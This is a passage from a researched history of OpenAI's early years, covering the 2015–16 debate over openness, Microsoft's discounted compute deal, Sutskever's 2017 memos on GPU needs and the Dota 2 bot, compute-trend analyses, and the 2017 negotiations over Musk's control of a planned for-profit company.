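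Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, answered them six days after the launch in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He imagined a race between two developers. Dr. Good tests his AI until he is confident that it is safe, while Dr. Amoral only wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins if they start from the same point. Dr. Good needs a head start, which he might get if the smartest researchers understand the danger and join his team. But if he publishes what they discover, he loses that head start, because Dr. Amoral can download the work and run it while Dr. Good is still testing.

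Alexander accepted that publishing could be sensible if AI improves slowly and is easy to control, because openness would then produce many AIs of similar ability and no single owner could dominate the rest. He feared a "hard takeoff", in which AI jumps from well below human intelligence to far above it in perhaps a month. He cited evolution as a precedent. It took about 20 million years to get from horned cattle to early humans with spears, but humans took only a few tens of thousands of years more to reach nuclear weapons. If AI advanced as abruptly, there would be no time for a balance among many AIs to form, and tests on a weak system might reveal little about how a much stronger one would behave.

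He thought a company with a monopoly on AI would be bad, but governments can break up monopolies, and even a world run by Google's Larry Page seemed to him much better than human extinction. He therefore believed the founders needed a far stronger case for openness than they had given.

Alexander had also talked to people in the field, whose comments suggested to him that competition was heating up. He suspected that OpenAI was really "an act of desperation", a gamble by people who cared about safety and were afraid of being overtaken. Musk's February emails fit this guess better than they fit what he and Altman had told Levy. In them, Musk worries repeatedly about falling behind, and the unredacted parts don't discuss how to make AI safe.

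On 2 January 2016 Hassabis emailed Musk to congratulate him on landing a Falcon 9 rocket and to criticize his interviews about open-sourcing AI. He warned that openness was no "panacea" for safety and that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous". He linked to Alexander's essay and asked for Musk's counterarguments. The copy in *OpenAI Email Archives* hides the sender's name, but the trial exhibit reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) identifies him as Hassabis. He had an obvious interest, because OpenAI was using openness to attract the people he wanted to hire and keep. But Alexander's argument doesn't depend on that interest, and it deserved an answer.

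Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues within minutes, and Sutskever replied in less than an hour. He fairly summarized the essay's argument that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything helps an unscrupulous person with an "overwhelming amount of hardware", and he didn't dispute it. As AI got closer, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once somebody had built it, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". In parentheses he added that sharing everything was still "the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later. The published emails contain no answer to Hassabis.

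Sutskever's plan depended on OpenAI recognizing, in time to stop publishing, that AI was close. OpenAI would probably have enough warning if progress was gradual, but it might have none in the hard takeoff that worried Alexander. Work it had already published would also remain available to everyone, including Google.

The need for hardware weakens part of Alexander's argument. Hibbard (2016) replied to the essay in March with *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, which begins with how much computing power the first human-level AI would need. If it needs a great deal, only large organizations can run the code, and a careless individual who downloads it can't. Hibbard wanted public opinion to turn against these organizations' secret projects. His argument eases the worry about openness where lone enthusiasts are concerned, but it doesn't answer the worry about a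 rich and careless laboratory.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took a middle position in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. According to the abstract, quoted in O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2016), openness about safety measures and goals is plausibly good, while openness about source code and science could lead to "a tightening of the competitive situation" just as advanced AI arrives. A laboratory with a small lead has less time for precautions. In August, Krakovna (2016) reported in *Clopen AI* that people working on AI safety still disagreed about openness, and that many were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create AGI.

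OpenAI told the press that its openness had limits, but did not mention recruiting. On 21 March 2016 Brockman sent Musk draft answers for a fact checker at WIRED, who had asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Brockman wrote that this seemed best in the short term, but that later "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". He added that OpenAI would still give away all the benefits of its research. Musk thought the draft sounded good.

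In May, Brockman told Musk that Google's policy staff wanted to speak to him, apparently because they feared that OpenAI would turn public opinion against proprietary AI. He planned to reassure them. "It's fine to make money off this stuff," he wrote, adding that OpenAI might one day have revenue too.

Openness was both a principle and a recruiting tool. The founders seem to have meant it when they said that everyone should share in the benefits of AI, but they expected to revise their policy of publishing the research, which was attractive in the short term mainly because it helped with hiring. Altman's plan of June 2015 already called for "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't", so Sutskever's email wasn't a retreat from an earlier promise among the founders. But the public and potential recruits heard Altman's statement to Levy that everything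 would be available, which went well beyond that plan.

In March 2024, OpenAI quoted Sutskever's email to show that Musk had never expected it to open-source AGI. The quotation in the body of the post stopped at "share the science", leaving out the remark about recruitment, which explains why the laboratory was sharing its science. The full email still supports OpenAI's point about what Musk accepted.

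### The Microsoft deal

OpenAI's reputation also got it computing at a discount. Amazon, one of the launch donors, was supplying $50 million of computing for $10 million, under a contract due for renewal in September 2016. The technology news site GeekWire found these terms in an internal Microsoft slide deck from that August. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had noticed Amazon's name in the launch announcement and asked his staff the next day, "Did we get called to participate?" The deck presented OpenAI as a chance to win a well-known customer from Amazon and create a "halo effect" around Microsoft's new GPU service.

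Altman told Musk in late August that he had negotiated a $50 million donation of computing over three years. Musk asked for the exact terms because "Gifts are only as good as the T&C". He slightly preferred Microsoft to Amazon but disliked Microsoft's marketing department.

Altman sent the terms on 16 September. Microsoft would supply computing with a list price of $60 million over three years, and OpenAI would pay $10 million, even if it hadn't used that much by the end. In return, OpenAI would test three Microsoft products, including a toolkit for building neural networks, and "evangelize" them to other researchers and developers. It would also promote Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, as its preferred public provider. Altman and Nadella would announce the partnership on stage at a Microsoft conference.

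About half an hour later, Musk told Altman that the terms made him "feel nauseous". He was willing to let Microsoft donate spare computing time, and to have people know about it, but he wanted no contract, no promotion, and the freedom for either side to stop at any time. Altman said that he had reacted the same way to the section on evangelizing and that Microsoft had already agreed to drop it. He explained that the founders had first wanted only spare capacity, but the team wanted more certainty that the computers would be available. Musk insisted on "No certainty either way."

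On 20 September Musk's chief of staff, Sam Teller, told him that Microsoft would go ahead "for a full $50m". OpenAI would not have to evangelize for Microsoft and would owe only a "good faith effort" at its own discretion, and either side could leave at any time. Musk agreed, as long as Microsoft didn't use the deal in "active messaging". He said that not seeming like "Microsoft's marketing bitch" was worth far more than $50 million to him.

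The Decoder was almost certainly wrong to read the revised figure as a $50 million payment by OpenAI, whose entire revenue that year was about $13 million. The figure matches the discount in the original offer, $60 million less $10 million, and Altman had called the same amount a donation in August. Musk therefore seems to have removed the marketing duties while keeping the full discount. In return, Microsoft could now withdraw the computers at any time, which was the risk that OpenAI's researchers had wanted to avoid.

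Microsoft and OpenAI announced their partnership in November 2016 with a blog post about plans to "democratize artificial intelligence", and OpenAI named Azure as its primary cloud platform.

### Musk's doubts about the nonprofit

The deadline Musk had set in February passed that same month. OpenAI's 2016 tax return lists the test version of Gym, a toolkit for programs that learn by trial and error, along with "nearly half a dozen comprehensive research papers", a conference and a new safety team. It was a respectable first year, but OpenAI had achieved nothing as striking as DeepMind's victory at Go.

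In December Musk wrote to associates at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was "moving very fast" and that he was afraid OpenAI wasn't on a path to catch up. He wrote that setting OpenAI up as a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move" because the "sense of urgency is not as high." Field lists the email among the trial exhibits released on 30 April 2026.

In the passage that Field quotes, Musk blamed a lack of urgency, didn't mention the price of computers, and didn't explain why a company would have worked faster. He may have thought that people who owned shares in OpenAI would push harder, which would fit his objection in November 2015 to paying its staff in YC stock. But OpenAI's legal form wasn't the only possible reason it was behind DeepMind, which had a five-year head start and Google's money. OpenAI had grown from nine named researchers and engineers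 to 52 employees in about a year, and its co-chair had admitted in July that he hardly had time to think about it.

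## 2017: how computing power became the main constraint

In December 2016 Musk blamed OpenAI's slow progress on a lack of urgency. Sutskever warned him in two memos, dated 12 June and 12 July 2017, that OpenAI had far too few GPUs. OpenAI published the memos in December 2024 with some redactions.

### One large experiment or many small ones

Sutskever sent the June memo to Musk, Brockman and one other person. He wrote that a laboratory can use a cluster, a group of linked computers, either to run many experiments at once or to run one big experiment quickly. He thought the second use accounted for 95% of progress, but he didn't explain where the figure came from.

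Suppose one GPU would take 256 days to train a neural network. A laboratory with 256 GPUs could train 256 such networks at once, each with different settings, but would still wait 256 days for the results. If the GPUs could share the work on a single network, the laboratory would have its result in about a day. It could also spend a week or two training a network so large that nobody with one GPU would attempt it.

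Training is hard to split across GPUs because it proceeds in steps. At each step, every GPU takes some of the examples and calculates how the network should change. The GPUs then average their results and update the network before the next step begins. Exchanging results takes time, and adding more examples to each step eventually brings little benefit. According to OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), these limits kept the largest projects of 2014 to 2016 to between 10 and 100 GPUs. Researchers then found ways around them. Sutskever's July memo cites a Facebook paper from a few months earlier, in which 256 GPUs trained an image-recognition network with almost no loss of efficiency.

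Sutskever concluded that Google could now do work that a university couldn't do at all, because hundreds of GPUs could run one experiment together. Previously, a big cluster had only allowed more experiments, so a university group could run the same ones as Google, just fewer of them. He estimated that the smallest competitive cluster was now 10 to 100 times larger than before. He wanted ten times as many GPUs within one or two months, and wrote that without them OpenAI couldn't accomplish its projects "even in theory". Musk replied the next morning that they should find "the least expensive way to ensure compute power is not a constraint".

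The change was real but less abrupt than Sutskever suggested, since few universities could have spared 100 GPUs for one project in 2015 either. One of his examples also fits his argument badly. He wrote that Google had recently used about a hundred times the normal amount of compute to design an image classifier. He probably meant neural architecture search, in which a program proposes network designs, trains each one, and uses the results to propose better ones. OpenAI later estimated the compute for that project by counting 12,800 separate networks, which is much closer to many small experiments than to one large one.

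### Training runs of seven to ten days

The July memo, "The business of building AGI", argued more broadly that slow computers might explain all the past failures that made people think of AI as hard. Clever researchers had failed at it for decades, but neural networks, one of the field's earliest ideas, started working once computers were fast enough. Sutskever still thought AGI required several missing ideas, such as how to build curious systems or apply familiar concepts in unfamiliar situations. He expected researchers to find them once they had the hardware to test them, just as physicists would make quick progress with a big enough particle accelerator.

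How much hardware they needed depended on how long researchers could wait for a result. Breakthroughs, he wrote, had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train. Researchers lose track of the details and can't keep improving an experiment if it takes longer, and they use a bigger model if it takes less time. Faster hardware therefore lets them try bigger experiments in the same week or so, and a laboratory with slow computers can't reach some discoveries however clever its staff are.

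The range of 7 to 10 days is too narrow. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that Sutskever helped build as a student, took five to six days on two GPUs, and a translation system he worked on at Google took ten days on eight. But other well-known results in OpenAI's 2018 analysis took 15, 28 and 30 days. Runs have since become much longer. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, finds that the training time of leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expects training time to reach nine months, roughly the longest that makes economic sense, around 2027. Developers can test ideas on small models before committing to one long run, so patience was less of a limit than Sutskever thought.

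### The request for 5,000 GPUs

Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 GPUs and Facebook's AI laboratory 15,000 to 20,000. DeepMind apparently gave each researcher 50 on request and had rented another 5,000 from Google Brain for AlphaGo. OpenAI had 600. Sutskever gave no source for his estimates of competitors' resources, which also leave out TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs for itself.

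He asked for an increase to 5,000 GPUs as soon as possible. He estimated that the equipment would cost no more than $12 million, or about $2,700 for each of the 4,400 extra GPUs, and that running it for the next year would cost another $5–6 million. The total of $17–18 million was more than OpenAI's revenue for 2016.

The request was for as many GPUs as DeepMind had rented for AlphaGo. With the 80 staff that Sutskever wanted by January 2018, OpenAI would have had about 62 GPUs per employee, up from 11 and slightly more than DeepMind allowed each researcher. Google Brain would still have had 20 times as many GPUs as OpenAI in total.

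Sutskever also wanted OpenAI to grow from 55 people to 120 by January 2019 and 200 by January 2020. He wrote that OpenAI was "now bottlenecked by number of smart people trying out ideas", so in July he saw a shortage of people as well as compute, but he expected the compute shortage to grow faster. He told Musk and Brockman that hardware spending would have to increase exponentially every year, but that AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". He didn't show how he arrived at that number.

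Ten billion dollars is about 833 times $12 million. If spending multiplies by *g* each year, the number of years it takes to get from one to the other is ln(833) ÷ ln(*g*):

| Growth in spending | Years from $12 million to $10 billion | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | 6.1 | Second half of 2023 |
| Tenfold a year | 2.9 | Mid-2020 |

The dates barely change if $10 billion is the total rather than the last year's budget, because that budget makes up most of the total. Even if spending only tripled each year, OpenAI would have needed $108 million for hardware in the third year. By the fifth year, its total hardware spending would have passed the $1 billion that its donors had pledged in 2015 and mostly not paid.

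### Fast computers and Google's computers

Sutskever argued from the record of neural networks since 2012 that nobody can build AGI on computers that are too slow. He also claimed that OpenAI needed about as much compute as Google or more. Karpathy went further in an email to Musk on 31 January 2018, writing that he suspected compute was necessary for AGI "and possibly even sufficient" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*).

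The scientific claim is plausible but hard to test, because anyone can blame a failure on slow computers. Some important results also needed very little compute. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the current web version of its 2018 analysis, lists several. One is the variational autoencoder, which OpenAI's Diederik Kingma had helped invent as a student. Another is Google's *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It came out in June 2017, the same month as Sutskever's first memo, and used nearly 20,000 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of later that year. The transformer supports Sutskever's claim in the long run, since it became so valuable largely because others trained it with enormous amounts of compute, but a small laboratory could have tested the original idea.

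He wrote that to be in "the business of building safe AGI", OpenAI needed to have the best AI results every year and "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". He hoped to get exclusive access to the chips that Cerebras, a hardware startup, was designing, because this would put OpenAI "far ahead of the competition". The value of exclusivity lay in keeping the chips from everyone else, since it wouldn't have made OpenAI's own experiments any faster.

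If the scientific claim had been the only consideration, OpenAI could have waited for faster hardware. Sutskever expected hardware for neural networks to get ten times faster every year for four or five years. If he was right, and new chips cost no more than old ones, a cluster of 5,000 up-to-date chips would match Google Brain's 100,000 GPUs of 2017 in about 16 months. OpenAI could then have repeated any of Google's 2017 experiments by the end of 2018. Google would have moved on by then, but that mattered only if it was important to be first, as Sutskever believed it was. He wrote that with enough money, OpenAI had "a real chance at setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born."

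### Teaching a bot to play Dota 2

OpenAI's main evidence that more compute brought better results came from Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five players fight, with each player controlling one hero. OpenAI started with a simpler one-on-one version and trained its bot by self-play. The bot began by acting randomly and played against copies of itself. It earned points for winning and for smaller successes, such as staying healthy, and training made the actions that earned points more likely. The improved bot then became the new opponent.

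In June, Sutskever called self-play "magical" because the opponent is always at the right level, and he considered it a key path to AGI. It also suited OpenAI, which wanted to turn money into progress. A system that learns from human examples needs somebody to collect them and can be only as good as they are. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) explains that in self-play the data improves automatically as the bot gets better, "given sufficient compute".

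The bot improved quickly. On 8 May 2017, a tester who ranked above only about 15% of players reported that he was improving faster than the bot. On 8 July, the bot barely won its first game against a semi-professional. In the second week of August it beat several of the world's best players, and on the 11th it beat Danil "Dendi" Ishutin, a former world champion, on stage at The International, the game's annual championship. OpenAI's announcement that day, *Dota 2* (2017), says the bot learned the game "from scratch by self-play".

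Compute was only part of the explanation. OpenAI credited improvements to every part of the system, including its algorithms. Its staff chose the lists of items the bot could buy, trained one opening maneuver separately, and added an item to the lists after a professional used it to win. On 20 July Sutskever had told Musk that the bot was "no longer exploitable", but visitors to The International later played more than 1,000 games against it and found three kinds of strategy that beat it.

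Still, the win gave OpenAI the kind of attention-getting result Musk had wanted by November 2016. On the evening of the win, he wrote to the other founders, "Time to make the next step for OpenAI. This is the triggering event." The next step was the for-profit company they had been discussing since July.

The full game, with five players on each side, is better evidence for Sutskever's view. By June 2018 OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks, was beating amateur teams. OpenAI (2018) reported that the system played 180 years of games every day, 80% of them against its current self and the rest against past versions. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and a move may pay off only much later. A scaled-up version of an existing algorithm was enough to plan that far ahead, though researchers, including OpenAI's, had generally expected this to require new algorithms.

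After OpenAI Five lost to professionals in August 2018, OpenAI gave it eight times as much training, and in April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions. OpenAI concluded that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale", but acknowledged that a method needing 45,000 years of practice can be impractical outside a game or simulation.

Sutskever was less accurate about the kind of hardware. In June 2017 he wrote that OpenAI had enough CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run the game itself, but needed ten times as many GPUs. A year later OpenAI Five trained on 256 GPUs, fewer than half the number OpenAI had in July 2017. It also used 128,000 CPU cores, while a single experiment in June 2017 had used thousands. This suggests that the five-player game was a weaker argument for thousands of GPUs than it seemed in 2017, though it doesn't prove that 600 would have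 been enough, because GPUs were getting faster and OpenAI had other projects that needed them.

### Altman asks Microsoft for $300 million of computing

OpenAI first hoped to get the extra compute from Microsoft, which was already supplying it at a large discount. In June 2017 Musk phoned Nadella to ask for 10,000 servers with Nvidia's latest GPUs. GeekWire reports that Musk thought afterwards there was "a good chance they will do it". According to a filing by Musk's lawyers quoted in PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2*, Nadella agreed to provide additional discounted compute. This was probably less than Musk had requested, because Microsoft's executives were soon treating a large expansion as a new question.

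After the win in August, Altman proposed a partnership on the five-player game. He told Nadella that it would need "something like $300M at Azure list prices" and that OpenAI could pay for some of that "but not that much". He predicted "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI". PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now* gives the list price of one GPU for an hour as $1.15 and OpenAI's price as $0.24. At the list price, $300 million would buy about 260 million hours, or roughly 30,000 GPUs running for a year. At OpenAI's price, the same hours would cost about $63 million.

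Altman was therefore asking for six times as many GPUs as Sutskever had requested in July, for a single project. Not all of the money would have gone on GPUs, and research involves many failed runs, but the request still looks very large compared with the 256 GPUs that OpenAI Five was using the following June. Brockman and Sutskever were also raising their estimates. According to Zilis's notes of 28 August, they thought the data center they needed would alone cost $100 million, more than eight times the equipment budget in the memo from six weeks earlier.

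Microsoft had expected to lose $15 million over three years on the 2016 deal, and OpenAI was using up its allowance in half that time. Jason Zander, who worked on Microsoft's cloud business, liked the publicity that Altman and Musk could bring but told Nadella, "I won't take a complete bath to do it." A few days later he calculated that the new deal would cost Microsoft about $150 million more than the existing contract, which made it "a non-starter".

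Altman then suggested working with Microsoft's Xbox division. He offered to share OpenAI's technology and intellectual property in return for more support for the Dota research. The Xbox team was interested, but not enough to cover the $35–50 million of computing that OpenAI was now asking for. OpenAI was still a charity with no investors, yet its co-chair was already prepared to trade its research for compute.

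The discussion continued on 10 January 2018, when Nadella wrote that Musk was telling everyone OpenAI was on the verge of big AGI breakthroughs. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was "highly skeptical" and complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft as "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had also seen no immediate breakthrough when he visited OpenAI about a year earlier, according to Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026). Zander worried that OpenAI might leave for Amazon and produce something important there.

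They also speculated, as outsiders, about why OpenAI cared so much about Dota. Shum thought Altman was "all about gaming and beating human champions perhaps motivated by DeepMind". Eric Horvitz, another senior researcher, suspected the project served Musk's wish to show people why they should fear AI. The founders clearly wanted publicity, since Brockman and Musk had agreed in July to reveal the bot around The International, but Sutskever also gave a serious scientific reason for the work in his memos.

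Microsoft turned down the expansion, and OpenAI rented the computing for Dota from Google instead. OpenAI had been founded so that somebody other than Google would build AGI, and it was now training its best-known system on Google's computers. It could evidently get a lot of compute without owning as much as Google did, as long as it could pay and Google was willing to rent to a competitor.

### "AI and compute"

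On 16 May 2018 OpenAI published figures for the trend that Sutskever had described to Musk. It estimated the compute used to train well-known AI systems, measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion (10¹⁵) operations per second for a day, or about 10²⁰ operations in total.

OpenAI counted the operations directly where it could. Otherwise it multiplied the number of GPUs by their speed, the training time and the share of that speed it thought they had really achieved, usually a third. For AlexNet, this gives:

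2 GPUs × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.006 petaflop/s-days

Direct counting gives 0.0054, so the two methods agree well in this case. OpenAI wanted its estimates to be correct within a factor of two or three, which is good enough for a trend this steep. Between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in 2017, the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. Better chips contributed, but OpenAI thought the main cause was that researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

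OpenAI later corrected some of the numbers. The original wording, preserved in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, was that compute doubled every 3.5 months and that Moore's Law, the usual rate of improvement in chips, would have produced a 12-fold increase over the same period. OpenAI had assumed that Moore's Law meant doubling every 18 months. It changed this to two years, which reduced the 12-fold increase to sevenfold and made the growth in AI compute look slightly more exceptional.

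In the same analysis, OpenAI said it believed that the hardware for the largest training runs of 2018 cost "single digit millions of dollars to purchase", so the $12 million Sutskever had requested would have paid for a cluster capable of any training run yet attempted. But OpenAI expected the trend to continue for several years "if sufficient economic incentive exists", partly because companies already owned large numbers of chips for running their products and could use some of them for training. As a charity with no product, OpenAI had neither those chips nor that incentive.

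Two months later, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that growth at this rate would soon become unaffordable, and growth did slow. The trend line ended with DeepMind's Go programs, which had used far more compute than any other system, and no published system passed AlphaGo Zero until 2021. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, puts the growth in compute for leading language models since 2020 at five times a year, a doubling every 5.2 months, compared with the roughly tenfold annual growth OpenAI had found. Over five years, tenfold annual growth multiplies compute by 100,000, and fivefold growth by about 3,000.

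Sutskever had expected faster hardware to supply much of the growth in computing power. Epoch AI finds that the computing power a dollar buys has risen by only 49% a year since 2023, while the cost of training has risen 3.5 times a year. The two figures cover different periods, but multiplying them gives roughly the fivefold growth in compute, so most of that growth has come from higher spending. If chips had become ten times faster every year at the same price, a laboratory could have kept up with fivefold growth while cutting its budget. The cost of staying competitive therefore rose faster than Sutskever's hardware forecast implied.

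### How the July forecasts turned out

The July memo contains several predictions with dates, some of which supported the case for money:

| Sutskever's forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI "completely" solves adversarial examples | End of August 2017 | Still unsolved |
| Robotics "completely solved" | July 2020 | Missed |
| AI proves a long-standing open theorem | July 2020 | Came true by 2026 |
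| AI consistently wins programming competitions | July 2020 | Missed; AI reached the top level around 2025 |
| Convincing chatbots, none of which passes the Turing test | July 2020 | Partly right; ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 |
| Enough compute for a chance of AGI from one overnight experiment | July 2021 at the earliest | Missed |
| Researchers find the algorithm for AGI | 2–4 years after that | No AGI by July 2025 |

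Sutskever usually predicted correctly what AI would be able to do, but expected it several years too early. His chatbot forecast came closest, because language models could write convincing passages by mid-2020, though they became popular only with ChatGPT. On 20 July 2017 he promised Musk that OpenAI's robot hand would solve a Rubik's cube that September, but it did not do so until 2019.

He also wrongly expected researchers to find the algorithm for AGI by having agents compete in a simulated world, as in Dota. The systems that made OpenAI famous instead learned mainly from text that people had written. His $10 billion limit for hardware looks much too low, since OpenAI has committed to spending $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud.

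## July 2017 to February 2018: the failed for-profit plan and Musk's departure

In his memo of 12 July 2017, Sutskever asked Musk and Brockman to discuss how OpenAI could pay for the computers he wanted. Over the next ten weeks, they and Altman negotiated most of the terms of a for-profit company. The talks broke down over how much power Musk would have in the company, and OpenAI spent the winter looking for money elsewhere.

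### Cerebras and China

Musk and Brockman talked on 13 July. Brockman texted Zilis that evening that they had discussed "the reverse merger idea a bit" for Cerebras, the startup whose chips Sutskever wanted for OpenAI alone. In a reverse merger, an organization joins an existing company and its own people end up running the combined business. OpenAI had no shares to offer Cerebras's owners, so it would probably have needed a company of its own for the deal. But Brockman wrote that the talk had turned to OpenAI's structure "independent of cerebras", so the merger wasn't the only reason he, Musk and Sutskever had begun to doubt the nonprofit form. Musk was still seeking donations, and was about to ask somebody for one at Sun Valley, the Idaho resort where media and technology executives meet each July.

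On 20 July Sutskever listed OpenAI's next tasks for Musk, including "Designing the for-profit structure" and negotiating merger terms with Cerebras. The merger never happened. In an email to Musk on 25 March 2018, included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Zilis wrote that Cerebras expected to have a chip for OpenAI to test that August and planned to give others remote access a month later, so OpenAI had evidently not secured exclusive access.

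On 21 July Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a New York Times article about Beijing's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He wrote that the Chinese "will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop" and called this "Maybe another reason to change course." Brockman replied "100% agreed" and outlined a path from research nonprofit to for-profit company to government project. Neither man explained why the risk of theft favored a company. A company could perhaps have afforded better security, but OpenAI could have published less without changing its legal form.

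OpenAI's lawyer showed the jury this exchange in April 2026. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) says Musk wanted to change course to keep up with business demands, but the only reason he gave in the email was China. The published emails about the new company are mostly about Musk and don't mention China again.

### August: the demand for control

On 11 August, the evening of the Dota win, Musk asked the other founders to meet him the next day to discuss OpenAI's "next step". According to Field, he offered them the use of a "haunted mansion" he had just bought near San Francisco and warned them about "party carnage".

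Brockman told the jury in May 2026 that Musk stormed out of a 2017 meeting after the others refused him absolute control. "I actually thought he was going to hit me," Brockman said, according to TechCentral.ie's *Musk ‘was going to hit me,’ OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026). Shopifreaks' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman testifies that Elon Musk demanded full control* (2026) dates the meeting to August and adds that Musk took a painting that Sutskever had commissioned for him and asked Brockman when he would be leaving OpenAI.

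Brockman was a defendant, and the published emails don't mention a physical threat, but the rest of his account fits what Musk did that month. Later in August, Birchall, who managed Musk's money, told Musk that he had "held off" on the usual quarterly donation of $5 million. When Birchall asked whether to keep holding it, Musk said yes.

According to Zilis's notes of 28 August, Brockman and Sutskever didn't mind Musk running the company at first. She wrote that they would accept him having "near full control" if he spent five to ten hours a week on it, and less control if he spent less time, because they feared he would otherwise make decisions without knowing enough. They also wanted a group wider than the other three founders to be able to overrule him in extreme cases. Their one "non-negotiable" was an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. They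 wanted power to be spread among more people after the first two or three years, whatever happened to the founders.

Brockman's instinct was that the founders should own equal shares. Zilis told Musk she disagreed, and seven minutes later, just after midnight, he replied, "This is very annoying." "Please encourage them to go start a company," he wrote. He added that he had had enough, but the talks continued.

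### The September terms

On 4 September Zilis and Brockman texted about Musk's latest proposal, which would always give him three board seats or a quarter of the seats, whichever was more. One of them wrote that he sounded "fairly non-negotiable on his equity being between 50-60" percent. The compilation credits that message, a secondhand report of what Musk said, to Brockman, while OpenAI's December 2024 post credits it to Zilis.

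A share table that Birchall sent Musk the same month supports it. Birchall described the table as Brockman and Sutskever's proposal. It gave Musk 51.20% of the company and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01% each, leaving 15.77% for everyone else. Each of the three would have owned about a fifth as much as Musk, roughly double the minimum in Zilis's notes. That month Musk told Brockman and Sutskever that they were "pushing too hard".

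Musk testified that his share should have reflected that he was OpenAI's biggest backer. OpenAI says he gave the others a different reason on a call, which was that he needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars.

Sutskever suggested a board on which Musk would have three seats and the other founders one each. Musk replied at 12:40 a.m. on 13 September that he should have the right to appoint four. He wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly." He wanted the board to grow to 12 people, or 16 if it really ended up "deciding the fate of the world". If he filled all his seats, his share of the votes would be:

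| Size of board | Musk's appointees | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (the founders' seats only) | 4 | 57% |
| 12 | 4 | 33% |
| 16 | 4 | 25% |

Musk called 25% his "min comfort level". But under his plan, all but one of the existing directors had to approve each new one. On a board of seven, that required six votes, so Musk's four appointees could have blocked any new director and preserved his majority indefinitely. His email set no deadline for expanding the board.

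His majority of the shares was more fragile. He would have lost it if the company had issued new shares amounting to just 2.4% of the enlarged total and other people had bought them. Bloomberg reported that he told the jury the founders meant his stake to shrink quickly in this way. The arithmetic supports his account, provided he didn't buy many of the new shares himself.

Altman testified that Musk promised to hold control only in the early days but refused to sign a contract saying so. He also recalled that when the others asked what would happen to Musk's control if he died, Musk said he hadn't thought about it much but that maybe it should pass to his children (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). OpenAI had given a similar account in a post that January. Both accounts come from Musk's opponents in the lawsuit, and the published emails from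 2017 don't mention the conversation.

The founders agreed more easily on the kind of company. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reproduces notes of a September call in which Musk and Sutskever settled on a "B-corp", their name for a public benefit corporation. Musk wanted to move from a nonprofit to "something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" without losing the "moral high ground", and the charity would survive "in some form".

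Both sides have exaggerated what these notes show. Musk's lawyers quoted the words about a philanthropic endeavor but omitted the part about leaving the nonprofit form. OpenAI answered that Musk had agreed to "the exact structure OpenAI has today". But in the present structure the charity appoints the company's directors, and nobody on the call suggested that arrangement. Sutskever said he preferred a single new company bound to the mission over a nonprofit alongside an ordinary company.

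That month, Musk texted Zilis and others that they should get going on the B-corp, "as I promised Greg and Ilya", and that he still hadn't heard from Altman. On 15 September, Birchall registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. on Musk's instructions.

### "Honest Thoughts"

Musk had ended his email of 13 September by saying that he had "a really good feeling about this." On 20 September, Sutskever sent him and Altman an email with the subject "Honest Thoughts", signed by Brockman and himself. Sutskever and Brockman wrote that they had been about to make their final commitment the day before when they realized they had withheld several serious concerns for fear of damaging the relationship or losing Musk and Altman as partners.

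Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk that they would give up their equity and make themselves "easily firable" if that was what it took to work with him. But they worried about the effect on the world if OpenAI succeeded, which they had avoided thinking about because it seemed "so hubristic". The terms gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said that he didn't want to control the final AGI, but he had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. They feared that as the company got closer to AGI, he would choose to keep his control, whatever he intended at the time.

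Musk had apparently told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because a company on track to AGI would be "much more important than any individual." In 2017 OpenAI could hardly have done without Sutskever, so his threat to quit carried weight. Once the company knew how to build AGI, it could let him go, and his threat would carry the least weight when he most needed it.

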